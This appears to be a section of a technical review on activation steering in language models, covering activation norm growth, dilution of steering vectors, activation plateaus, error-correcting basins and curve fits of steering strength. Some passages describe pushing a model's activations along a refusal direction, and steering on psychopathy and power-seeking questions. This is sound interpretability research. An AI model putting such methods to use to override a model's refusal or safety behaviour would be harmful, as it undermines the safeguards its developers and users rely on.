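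Activation norms often grow exponentially across layers. *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) reports this in an analysis of 38 open models, and Vu and Nguyen found it in every model they tested, though the patterns differed even within one family. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives growth rates of 11% per layer for GPT-2 small, 8% for Gemma-2-2B and 33% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The Qwen rate can't hold throughout the network, because activations grew by a factor of only 4.4 over the range that the paper analysed, and growth of 33% per layer would reach that in about five layers.

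In the Eiffel Tower experiment, by contrast, activation norms in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct grew roughly linearly, with the norm at each layer about equal to the layer's number. This measurement used a single text, the opening lines of *Moby Dick*. Linear and exponential growth are also hard to tell apart over a short range of layers. If norms grow 4.5% per layer for 20 layers, the exponential curve stays within about 10% of a straight line between the same endpoints.

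The total growth from first layer to last varies even more than the rate. *The residual growth landscape*, a survey of 43 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, found ratios from 5 in an OLMo-2 model to 2,747 in Qwen3-1.7B, with no correlation with model size. These ratios depend heavily on the measurement method, and the survey warns that its values for the same model can differ between experiments. It gives a ratio of 510 for GPT2-XL, about a hundred times the growth between layers 5 and 41. Rapid growth in the first few layers may explain part of the gap, and the first token may also contribute if the survey included it.

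Activation norms also differ between models at comparable depths. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared GPT-J, Pythia and Llama at five depths, all before the final layers. Activations in GPT-J and Pythia were between 4.8 and 20.1 times as long as in Llama at the same depth. A push with a relative strength of 0.5 in Llama would therefore have a relative strength of only 0.02 to 0.10 in the other two.

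### How growth dilutes a steering vector

Suppose we add a steering vector at right angles to an activation, with k = 0.5, and the residual stream carries it unchanged through 20 layers. Meanwhile, the rest of the activation grows by 4.5% per layer, to 1.045²⁰ ≈ 2.4 times its original length. The vector's relative strength falls to

0.5 / 2.4 ≈ 0.21.

At the first layer, the vector turns the activation by 27°. Twenty layers later, the same vector accounts for a turn of only 12°.

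Adding the vector at the later layer with k = 0.5 would require a coefficient 2.4 times as large. If we used that coefficient at the earlier layer instead, k would start at 1.2, and the next block would receive an activation rotated by 50°.

If the activation norm grows linearly with depth, the dilution depends on the layer where the steering vector is added. For example, if the norm equals the layer number and k starts at 0.5, the norm grows fivefold between layers 5 and 25, and k falls to 0.10. Between layers 10 and 30, the norm grows threefold, and k falls from 0.5 to 0.17. A vector added early therefore loses relative strength faster than one added late. Under exponential growth, the loss over 20 layers is the same wherever the vector is added.

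A sweep that uses the same coefficients at every layer therefore compares different relative strengths. Raj avoided this when comparing seven depths by fixing k at 0.20 and calculating each layer's coefficient from its average activation length. This equalizes the relative strength at the layer where the vector is added, but not how much of its effect remains at the output.

The dilution example leaves out how later layers respond to the steering vector, which they take as input. If each layer added 4.5% to the vector's length, k would stay at 0.5. If the layers wrote vectors in the opposite direction, k would fall faster than in the example.

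In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the angle between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to, using Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The first few layers mostly reinforced the stream, but the rest of the first half tended to oppose it, which they interpret as erasing features. From around the middle of the network, layers strengthened what was already there. At about the same depth, the outputs also became much smaller relative to the stream, and they grew again only in the last few layers.

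This suggests that a vector added in the first half of the model may shrink through cancellation as well as dilution. But Csordás and colleagues measured unsteered activations as a whole, and a layer could partly cancel most of the stream while amplifying one concept. In Vu and Nguyen's measurements, the average projection of activations onto a feature direction grew through the early and middle layers and declined only slightly near the end. If later layers amplify an added vector as they do a concept that arises from the prompt, they could offset much of its dilution. Testing this requires measurements on a steered model.

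Growth in the residual stream's norm also dilutes the layers' own outputs, and several research groups treat this as a design flaw. *SiameseNorm* (2026) argues that deeper layers have to learn ever larger outputs to keep contributing meaningfully. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) rescales each layer's output so that its contribution doesn't depend on the stream's norm. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the Kimi team replaces the plain sum of layer outputs with a weighted sum that lets a model draw on earlier layers selectively. A steering vector would be diluted differently in such networks.

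Existing models seem to rely on their growth, however. When *The residual growth landscape* rescaled nine trained models to make growth uniform across layers, perplexity got worse in eight of them, and in Qwen3-0.6B it rose by more than 2,000%.

### The effective layer horizon

If old contributions keep shrinking relative to new ones, an early layer's output might have little effect on a late layer. At 4.5% growth per layer, a contribution loses half its relative length in about 16 layers. The effective layer horizon is a way to test this. It is the smallest n for which the model works about as well when every layer can read only the outputs of the n layers before it.

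An experiment on GPT2-XL restricted each layer's input in this way and measured the cross-entropy of the model's predictions. The cross-entropy was close to 9 with a horizon of one layer, compared with 3.14 for the unmodified model. It fell smoothly as the horizon lengthened, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. This fits a gradual loss of influence, but part of the recovery comes from restricting fewer layers. A horizon of 25 changes nothing for the first 25 layers, which is more than half of the model. The same test on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, showed no clear horizon.

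For steering, a short horizon would mean that a vector added early affects late layers mainly by changing the outputs of the layers in between, although the vector itself would still reach the final normalization.

The results from Llama 3.1 70B don't fit a short horizon well. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of the network, the outputs of later layers changed little, although the final prediction did change. These layers evidently don't depend much on the layers immediately before them, so most of their useful input must come from further back. But skipping one layer is a much milder intervention than removing everything beyond a horizon, and the two models differ in size and training.

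### Variation between tokens

Activation lengths also vary within a layer. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. Aparin and Gaintseva calculated it for seven models at three quarters of their depth, averaging over ten collections of text that included news, stories, scientific papers and code. The last column of the table uses their figures to show how far one fixed push would turn a generated token's activation if it were one standard deviation longer or shorter than average. The push is at right angles to each activation, with k = 0.5 for an activation of average length.

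| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens | Turn for longer and shorter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% | 23° to 31° |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% | 24° to 30° |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% | 24° to 29° |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% | 24° to 30° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% | 15° to 78° |
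| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% | 22° to 32° |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% | 23° to 31° |

In most of the instruction-tuned models, steering with a fixed coefficient rotates the activations of most generated tokens by similar angles. The angles vary more in the base Llama model, which has no instruction tuning. Its range of angles is approximate, because activation norms that vary this much are unlikely to be spread evenly around their mean.

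Differences in starting angle widen the spread. If two activations of average length have concept scores of 0.2 and −0.2, the first points slightly towards the concept and the second slightly away. A push of k = 0.5 turns the first by 24° and the second by 29°, raising their scores to 0.58 and 0.29. The same push can therefore leave some tokens in a response with twice the concept score of others. Aparin and Gaintseva observed such a spread when they tuned a fixed coefficient to reach a target score on average.

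### The unusual first token

The high figures for all prompt tokens come largely from the beginning of the prompt. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token's activation can have a far larger norm than the rest. Many models put the same start marker before every prompt, and that marker's activation doesn't depend on the text after it, because tokens can't attend to later tokens.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) measured how long the first token's activation gets, relative to normal, in sixteen models. It peaked at about 310 times the normal length in Llama-3.1-8B and 203 times in Mistral-7B, both at layer 2. The peak was 11 times the normal length in Gemma-3-12b, between 3.4 and 5.7 times in the Qwen3.5 models, and between 1.5 and 2.7 times in the OLMo-2 models. A push with k = 0.5 for an ordinary token would turn an activation 310 times as long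 as that token's by less than a tenth of a degree.

Such a token can also distort the reported relative strength. In a prompt of 50 tokens where the first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, the average length is about three times that of the other 49. An experimenter who divides by this average will report a k that is about a third of the correct value for those 49 tokens.

If bamdad's averages included the first token of short prompts, that might partly explain why the formality vector broke Qwen2.5-7B's text at such a low reported k. But a k three times as high would still rotate the activations of ordinary tokens by only about 9°, far less than the rotation at which the Eiffel Tower model lost fluency.

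### Gemma's extra normalization

Activation norms in Gemma-2-9B-it vary unusually widely, even at a single position, the last token of the prompt. The variation depends on the text, and was 17% for biomedical questions and 88% for scientific papers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it stayed between 5% and 13% on all ten collections.

Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to Gemma's architecture. Gemma normalizes the input to each attention or feed-forward block, as most models do, but it also normalizes the output before adding it to the stream:

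r = h + Norm(Attention(Norm(h))).

The extra normalization can't be sufficient to cause the variation, because the smaller Gemma-2-2B has the same design and much steadier activation lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured eight models on the final tokens of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. From layer 3 onwards, the coefficient of variation never exceeded 12.8% in Gemma-2-2B, and the highest value in any model was 14.6%, in GPT-OSS-20B. Aparin and Gaintseva found 51% for Gemma-2-9B-it on TruthfulQA questions. The two measurements differ in model size and in the tokens they used, so the extra normalization may still contribute to the variation.

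Output normalization may have a clearer effect on the first token. Gahtan and colleagues trained Gemma-style models from scratch with and without it, and removing it produced a spike in the first token's activation norm. This would fit with Gemma-3-12b having a much lower peak than Llama and Mistral. But the models they trained had only 270 million parameters and were trained only briefly, so the result may not hold for the released models.

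### Equal relative strength does not mean equal effect

Ignoring activation lengths can create false trends. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the same coefficient for all of them. This gave relative strengths from 0.12 to 0.27, with no consistent relation to model size. Larger models appeared easier to steer, but this trend disappeared once the paper corrected for activation length. It also disappeared after a change to either the outcome measure or the way of choosing the layer and strength, so length was only one of several causes.

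The same k gave different results in different models. At k = 1 and two thirds of the way through the network, steering passed the paper's tests for 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts, from the smallest model to the largest. When the layer and strength were instead chosen for each model using separate concepts, the rates ranged from 71% to 100%.

Growth in length also poorly predicts how fragile a model is. *The residual growth landscape* removed layers from a set of models and found almost no correlation between growth and the resulting damage (r = −0.09). GPT2-XL, with a growth ratio of 510, deteriorated gradually, while Falcon-H1, with a ratio of 9, was the most fragile in the test.

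The length of an activation may also carry information. Classifiers given only activation lengths could barely detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity. But Zhang, Ding and colleagues report in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that length tracks how intensively a model is reasoning. If so, a fixed coefficient would change the direction of activations less at the steps where the model is reasoning hardest. Scaling the steering vector to the length of each token's activation would remove that difference.

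## Perturbation experiments: plateaus and thresholds inside later layers

Normalization explains why a steering curve levels off, but not why it often starts flat. The layers after the intervention could explain the flat start if small changes to an activation have little effect on their output and larger changes have a strong effect. Researchers have looked for this behaviour by changing one activation in small steps and recording the output at each step, usually without trying to steer the model.

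### Moving one activation towards another

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, use pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the last token's activation at an early layer. The earlier tokens have the same activations in both runs, because a token can't attend to later ones.
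2. Construct a series of activations between the two. Their direction turns evenly from the first to the second, and their length changes in equal steps, so that none of them is unusually short.
3. Run the model again for each of these activations, putting it in place of the last token's own activation and letting the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Compare each output x with the outputs for the two original prompts, x₁ and x₂, by calculating the relative distance

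d = ‖x − x₁‖ / (‖x − x₁‖ + ‖x − x₂‖).

If the output moved in a straight line at a constant rate, d would rise steadily from 0 to 1. It nearly does for some pairs of prompts, but for others it stays near 0 for much of the way, jumps, and then stays near 1. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus, and the jump marks the boundary between them. Because x is the list of logits, the output softmax can't cause the jump.

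### Plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT-2

This line of work began with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took ten-token passages of web text and turned the last token's activation, just after the first layer, in random directions while keeping its length fixed. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Starting from a real activation, the divergence barely changed until the turn reached about 40°. To turn the activation that far, a vector added at right angles to it would need to be 0.84 times as long as the activation. When they started from a randomly generated vector instead, they found no such plateau.

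Turning an activation towards another real activation moved the output off its plateau at a smaller angle than turning it towards a random point. Heimersheim and Mendel called directions towards real activations "sensitive".

They had expected both results from the theory of superposition, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concept directions can't all be at right angles. If two of them have a cosine of 0.1, writing one concept at a strength of 1 also adds 0.1 along the other. With many concepts and many layers, these small errors could add up to more than the real signals. According to the error-correction hypothesis, later layers prevent this by suppressing amounts of a concept below a threshold and passing on larger ones. A random push spreads thinly over many concept directions and stays below the threshold on each, while a push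 towards a real activation concentrates on fewer.

A commenter objected that a model would show much the same behaviour without superposition, as long as it worked correctly and represented concepts linearly. Heimersheim accepted that superposition wasn't necessary, but still thought the results required some kind of error correction.

The finding about sensitive directions has held up less well. Moving an activation h towards a target t means adding a multiple of t − h, which also removes some of h. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that this removal accounted for much of the effect. They therefore used the difference between two other activations, t₁ − t₂, and added it at every token of about 16,000 passages. In this fairer comparison, they found almost no difference, on average, between pairs of real activations and pairs of random vectors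 with matching statistics. Heimersheim later added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in its result.

Turner and colleagues also used a difference between two real activations when they built a steering vector from "Love" and "Hate". The correction suggests that when the two activations are arbitrary and don't contrast along a shared concept, the model is hardly more sensitive to the direction between them than to suitably matched noise.

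KL divergence is a poor measure for detecting plateaus, because it starts flat even in a purely linear model. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the divergence caused by a small push grows with α², as the cross-entropy does, so its slope at α = 0 is zero even though the model has no later layers to suppress the push. In practice, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) got a step-like curve even when they changed the activation just before the unembedding matrix, in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*.

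They therefore measured the distance between activations after the last layer. The jump remained, but the curve before it rose gently rather than staying flat, so the later layers seem to dampen small changes without removing them. On average, the curve was steepest after a push of about 21 towards real activations and 26 towards random ones, or about 0.37 and 0.47 times the typical activation length of 56.

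Giglemiani and colleagues also compared the effects of perturbing real and synthetic activations. They built the synthetic ones by adding together features from a sparse autoencoder, in some cases matching how common the features were and the angles between them. Real activations had flatter plateaus than any of the synthetic ones, and than random vectors with the same mean and covariance. The plateaus therefore depend on more than an activation's length and its approximate position among the others.

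### Stable regions in larger models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended the experiment to five OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books and, for each pair, moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value in one passage to its value in the other. The jump in the median curve was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. The architecture, with its softmax, normalization and feed-forward networks, therefore does not produce plateaus without training.

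Janiak and colleagues coloured each point on a plane through three real activations according to which of those activations' outputs the model's output at that point most resembled. In the untrained OLMo-7B, the colours blended gradually. As training went on, they separated into solid areas with narrow borders between them. The researchers call these areas stable regions.

The jump also appears in the log-odds, where the simplified models of steering predict a straight line. In Qwen2-0.5B, the most likely next word is "quiet" after "The house at the end of the street was very" and "a" after "The house at the end of the street was in". As Janiak and colleagues moved from one prompt's activation to the other's, the difference between the two words' logits also stayed flat, jumped, and then flattened again.

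It is less clear what the regions represent. Janiak and colleagues suggest that they follow differences in meaning, because changing "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" gave nearly a straight line. But in a larger set of pairs from Qwen2-0.5B, the two passages consistently ended in the same token when the curve was gentlest, and in different tokens when it was steepest. After only one layer, an activation still depends heavily on its own token. These regions may therefore follow the token's identity as much as the text's meaning, and two activations with the same last token may be too close to have a boundary between them.

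The jump does not seem to come from any single unit switching on or off. Between two passages, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last feed-forward network changed sign, but the output typically crossed only one boundary.

### Which part of a layer produces the plateaus

Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They recorded the activations at every layer after the intervention and found that each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. Intervening earlier also sharpened the curve at the last layer. To separate the effect of the number of layers passed from the effect of their position in the model, they fixed the distance between intervention and measurement and moved both through the network. Early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones, though both sharpened it.

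They then froze one part of every layer at a time. To freeze attention, they replaced each attention block's output at every step with its average over all the steps between the two activations, so that attention could not contribute to the differences between steps. The curves changed little. When they froze the feed-forward networks in the same way, the plateaus disappeared, although attention and normalization could still respond to each step. This suggests that in GPT-2 Large the feed-forward networks are necessary for the plateaus and close to sufficient.

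A commenter on the post argued that attention could not have caused the plateaus, because it only compares and rotates its inputs. Shinkle replied that attention's softmax can produce plateaus. Suppose a token attends to ten tokens, nine of which have a score of 0. The tenth gets 0.2% of the attention if its score is −4, half if its score is 2.2, and 98% if its score is 6. Raising its score from −10 to −4 or from 6 to 12 would barely change its share. Attention could therefore produce plateaus in other circumstances, even though it contributed little to the ones in this experiment.

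To test the role of normalization, Shinkle and Heimersheim used a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned after replacing LayerNorm with a linear operation. Its curves were almost identical to the ordinary model's, so a model can have plateaus without any normalization at inference. But this version began as a model with LayerNorm. As Shinkle and Heimersheim point out, its feed-forward networks may have learned to perform a function that LayerNorm used to provide, and a model trained without LayerNorm from the start might be different.

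LayerNorm may still sharpen the boundary in the ordinary model. Activations get shorter near the boundary, so a step of a given length changes their direction more.

### How small peaks multiply into a step

The plateaus build up gradually because the layers' sensitivities multiply. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each entry of a network's output changes with each entry of its input. In every layer, the feed-forward network's Jacobian was largest at about the same point on the path from one activation to the other, and the output jumped there.

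By the chain rule, the slope of a series of functions is the product of their individual slopes:

dxₙ/dx₀ = f₁′(x₀) · f₂′(x₁) · … · fₙ′(xₙ₋₁),

where x₀ is the position at the intervention and xᵢ the position after layer i. As an illustration, suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes how far an activation has moved, and every layer changes it by the same rule:

f(x) = x − 0.4 · sin(2πx) / 2π.

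The slope of this function is 0.6 at either end and 1.4 in the middle, so one layer bends the line only slightly.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

No layer in this example contains a sharp threshold, but after six layers the slope is 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05 at the ends and 1.4⁶ ≈ 7.5 in the middle. Moving the input from 0 to 0.2 has almost no effect on the output, while moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 produces more than four fifths of the total change.

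Real layers differ from one another and act on thousands of dimensions, so the example shows only how the multiplication works. As in the measurements, however, its peak in sensitivity narrows in deeper layers. Each layer pulls the intermediate activations towards one end or the other, leaving fewer near the boundary for the next layer to separate.

### From plateaus to steering curves

Plateaus could explain why a steering curve starts flat and then shifts suddenly. If an activation starts inside a plateau, a weak push leaves it there, and the later layers dampen the effect. The output changes quickly once the push is strong enough to reach the boundary, and settles again if there is another plateau beyond it. This pattern can appear in the logits, before the softmax adds its own S-curve. Activations for different prompts also start at different distances from the boundary, which would give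 each prompt its own threshold.

There is some evidence that steering vectors, too, act through the feed-forward networks. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a trained steering vector at the second-to-last layer acted almost entirely through that layer's feed-forward network rather than through attention. But with so few layers left, one wouldn't expect strong plateaus there.

The experiments on GPT-2 Large differ from ordinary steering in three ways, so they don't show that plateaus shape steering curves. First, they move the activation towards another real activation, so the curve has to end at a normal output, whereas a steering vector has no natural stopping point. Second, they change only the last token, so attention draws only on unchanged activations from earlier tokens. Steering usually changes many tokens at once, and if αv changes those earlier activations too, attention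 may contribute more to the curve than the freezing experiment suggests. Third, most steering takes place in the middle layers, which leaves fewer layers to sharpen a boundary. When Janiak and colleagues moved their intervention in Qwen2-1.5B from the first layer to the seventh, the curves became smoother, although a clear jump remained.

Bigelow and colleagues' results also limit how much plateaus can explain, because a large plateau would have made the log-odds depart from the straight line they fitted. But they fitted averages over many prompts, which could hide steps in individual prompts. Plotting the log-odds for a single prompt against a fine series of strengths could reveal any steps, without the effects of averaging or the softmax.

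### Do steering vectors cross the boundaries?

In 2026, several groups repeated the perturbation experiments with steering vectors. *Finding Features in Transformers*, a preliminary report that Ferreira da Silva co-wrote, uses difference-of-means vectors for changing English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell and male to female. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, turning the last token's activation in these directions ended the plateau at much smaller angles than turning it in random ones. Plain addition, which lets the activation's length change, gave the same result, so keeping the length fixed didn't cause the difference.

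Features from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like random directions in these tests. This might be one reason the Eiffel Tower vector, which came from a sparse autoencoder, needed a relative strength of about 0.5. But the comparison is loose, because Louapre steered at layer 15 and these tests intervened at layer 2 or 7.

The most direct comparison with steering is in a comment under the report. Ferreira da Silva writes that the share of Mandarin tokens in Qwen 3's output peaked at about 80% when the activation had turned by about 20°, close to the angle where the perturbation curve peaked. Mandarin first appeared at about the angle where that curve began to rise, as we would expect if the plateau causes the flat start. But the comparison covers only one concept in one model, without published numbers, and Ferreira da Silva notes that the result varies with the input and the concept.

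Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, then tested whether the model treats concept directions differently from mixtures of them. In six models, they measured the smallest angle at which the response reached a set threshold, for two vectors separately and for various mixtures of the two. They described the results with an exponent p. If x and y are the components of a push along the two directions, each divided by the amount needed to reach the threshold on its own, the mixture reaches the threshold when

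|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1.

When p = 2, only the combined length of the push matters. When p is larger, a push along a mixture of the two directions has to be longer than a push along either one alone, as the error-correction hypothesis predicts. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for difference-of-means vectors and about 2.02 for both random directions and differences between random groups of activations. For difference-of-means vectors, p was also above 2 in the other five models.

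The effect is consistent but small. To match a push along one direction, an equal mixture of two directions has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long, which is only about 5% longer when p = 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their vectors only approximate the directions the model uses. In a small artificial network with known directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated the vectors away from those directions. They acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect a more general robustness that pulls unusual activations back towards normal ones without correcting individual concepts.

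Steering along a direction the model is sensitive to can produce a large response that isn't the intended one. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) uses the second derivatives of a measure of the target behaviour to look for the changes to a steering vector that affect behaviour most erratically. Across three models and four behaviours, steering along these directions pushed behaviour the wrong way for 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition.

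### Steering as a move between basins

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, make the strongest case that steering works by crossing boundaries. They rotate an activation through a full circle and measure how fast the output of a few layers changes at each angle. Where the output changes slowly, the layers bring nearby activations closer together. Finlayson and colleagues call such a region a basin.

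Random pairs of real activations usually had a barrier between them, where the output changed quickly. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance also lay in basins, but pairs of them tended to share one. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with high accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. This refines the earlier GPT-2 result, because here the barriers between real activations distinguished them from synthetic ones more clearly than the flat areas around them did.

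They then examined the direction of a difference-of-means vector for refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. At many tokens of a response, this direction had two basins, one for complying and one for refusing. When they moved only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused, and most of its later tokens landed in the refusal basins without further steering. This single example shows that crossing a boundary at one token can change a whole response, so a sharp threshold at the first token could make the score for the entire response jump.

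In a larger test, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16. If steering works by moving activations between basins, a fixed strength should fail on tokens whose activations stop short of the Chinese basin or overshoot it. They therefore chose a strength for each token that put its activation at the point in the neighbouring basin where the output changed most slowly. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese, for 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. They tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia.

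| How the strength was chosen | Wikipedia | Other web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled difference of means | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Set by the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token, found by trying them | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Setting the strength by the basin beat the best fixed strength on both sets of text, which supports the idea that the basins matter for steering. On Wikipedia, though, it gained only 1 percentage point, while using the best strength for each token would have gained 11. On other web pages, it gained about 3 of a possible 7.5. Either most of the variation in the best strength has some other cause, or the method locates the basins imprecisely. Finlayson and colleagues didn't compare the method with simpler ways of adapting the strength, such as turning every activation by the same angle, so part of the gain could come from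 adapting to each token, even without using the basins.

Other results are harder to reconcile with basins. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared effective steering vectors with the change an activation naturally undergoes when the model's task changes. The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Pushes of the natural size had little effect. That alone would fit a wide plateau, but replacing the activation at one layer with the model's natural activation for the target task produced less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at all the remaining layers.

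An activation taken from the target task should already be in the right basin, so in these two cases successful steering did something other than move the activation to its natural position for that task. The later layers may restore the original task from other tokens, which the replacement left unchanged, and it may take an unnaturally large steering vector to override this restoration.

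## Curve fits and geometry: the case that strong steering leaves the normal range of activations

Shih and colleagues found that effective steering vectors can be far longer than the natural changes in an activation, which suggests another reason why strong steering fails. Ordinary text produces activations in only part of activation space, and training prepares the later layers to handle only that part. Adding a long steering vector may move the activation outside this region, where the later layers no longer produce sensible output. Researchers often call the region a manifold, the geometric term for a surface, possibly curved, with any number of dimensions. An activation outside it is called off-manifold.

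The worst results of the coefficient sweeps are consistent with strong steering pushing activations off their normal manifold. In the sweep by Cao and colleagues, mean coherence dropped to 26 out of 100 at a strength of 3 and to 4 at a strength of 5. But these drops don't show that leaving the manifold was the cause, because normalization and thresholds in later layers also change the output as strength increases.

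### Separating preference from utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, express the off-manifold idea in equations. They divide the effect of steering into preference, how strongly the model favours the concept, and utility, its ability to give a coherent and relevant answer regardless of that preference. For each question they take a matched pair of written answers, A₊ with the concept and A₋ with its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review, and compute the probability that the steered model assigns to each.

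They assume that each probability is a product of two parts:

P(A₊) = P(useful) · P(positive)

P(A₋) = P(useful) · P(negative),

where P(positive) and P(negative) add up to 1. Dividing one line by the other cancels the shared part, and adding the lines isolates it:

preference log-odds = log(P(A₊) / P(A₋))

utility log-odds = log((P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))).

Suppose steering changes the probability of the favourable review from 2% to 3% and the probability of the unfavourable one from 6% to 1%. Preference rises from −1.1 to 1.1, but utility falls from −2.4 to −3.2 because the two reviews together have become less likely.

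This method needs no judge and can measure preference even at strengths where the model's own text is incoherent. The utility score is less convincing because it counts only two of the many possible good answers. A steered model that writes an excellent review in different words gets a low score. Xu and colleagues also allow using the average loss per token instead of the total when the answers differ in length, but the result is then no longer a probability. For example, if both answers have an average loss of 0.5, the two terms add up to 1.21.

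They steered layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions about psychopathy, questions about power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They tested difference-of-means vectors, trained vectors and scaled changes to the model's weights. All of these methods produced curves of much the same shape.

The preference log-odds change almost linearly at small steering strengths, bend in a transitional region, and then flatten. Utility is usually highest near α = 0, declines in both directions, and eventually levels off. In some cases a small amount of steering slightly improves utility, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the unsteered activation isn't exactly on the manifold.

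But a utility peak near zero doesn't require a manifold. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which has no off-manifold region, steering in either direction raises the cross-entropy of ordinary text. Utility is computed from the cross-entropy of two written answers, so it could peak near zero for the same reason, or slightly to one side of zero if training was imperfect.

### The validity-decay formula

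To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues introduce validity, a number between 0 and 1 for how reliably the rest of the model can decode an activation. They assume that validity is high on the manifold and falls with distance from it. Steering moves the activation along a straight line, so they write average validity as a function of the strength alone (m in their notation, α here):

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p).

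The formula has three parameters:

- α₀ is the strength at which the line meets the manifold, so validity is highest there.
- L sets how far the activation can move before validity drops noticeably. It is large if the line runs nearly parallel to the manifold and small if it cuts across. Because the formula squares the distance, the natural unit of distance is √L.
- p is the decay exponent. A larger p makes validity fall faster once the activation is far away.

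With α₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 1 without steering, 0.8 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.2 at 4. Each parameter has separate values for positive and negative strengths, because models can be easier to steer in one direction than the other.

Validity then scales both log-odds:

preference log-odds = (aα + β) · D(α) + b

utility log-odds = β′ · D(α) + b′.

Here a is the slope steering would have without decay, β and β′ depend on the unsteered activation, and b and b′ are the values that remain when validity reaches zero. While D stays close to 1, preference follows the straight line Bigelow and colleagues found. Utility has no term in aα because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector is nearly perpendicular to whatever direction represents utility. Under that assumption, steering can harm utility only by lowering validity.

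### What the fits show

Xu and colleagues measure the quality of a fit by R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the curve accounts for. For steering vectors, R² was between 0.93 and 0.99 for preference and between 0.97 and 0.99 for utility. They also fitted the formula to separate test questions, and checked whether a curve fitted to the training questions could predict the test results. A negative R² means that the curve predicts worse than a horizontal line at the average. These are the results for difference-of-means vectors:

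| Model and questions | Preference, main fit | Preference, fitted to test questions | Preference, predicted from training questions | Utility, predicted from training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, psychopathy | 0.97 | 0.89 | −0.14 | 0.97 |
| Gemma, power-seeking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, AxBench | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, psychopathy | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
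| Qwen, power-seeking | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, AxBench | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

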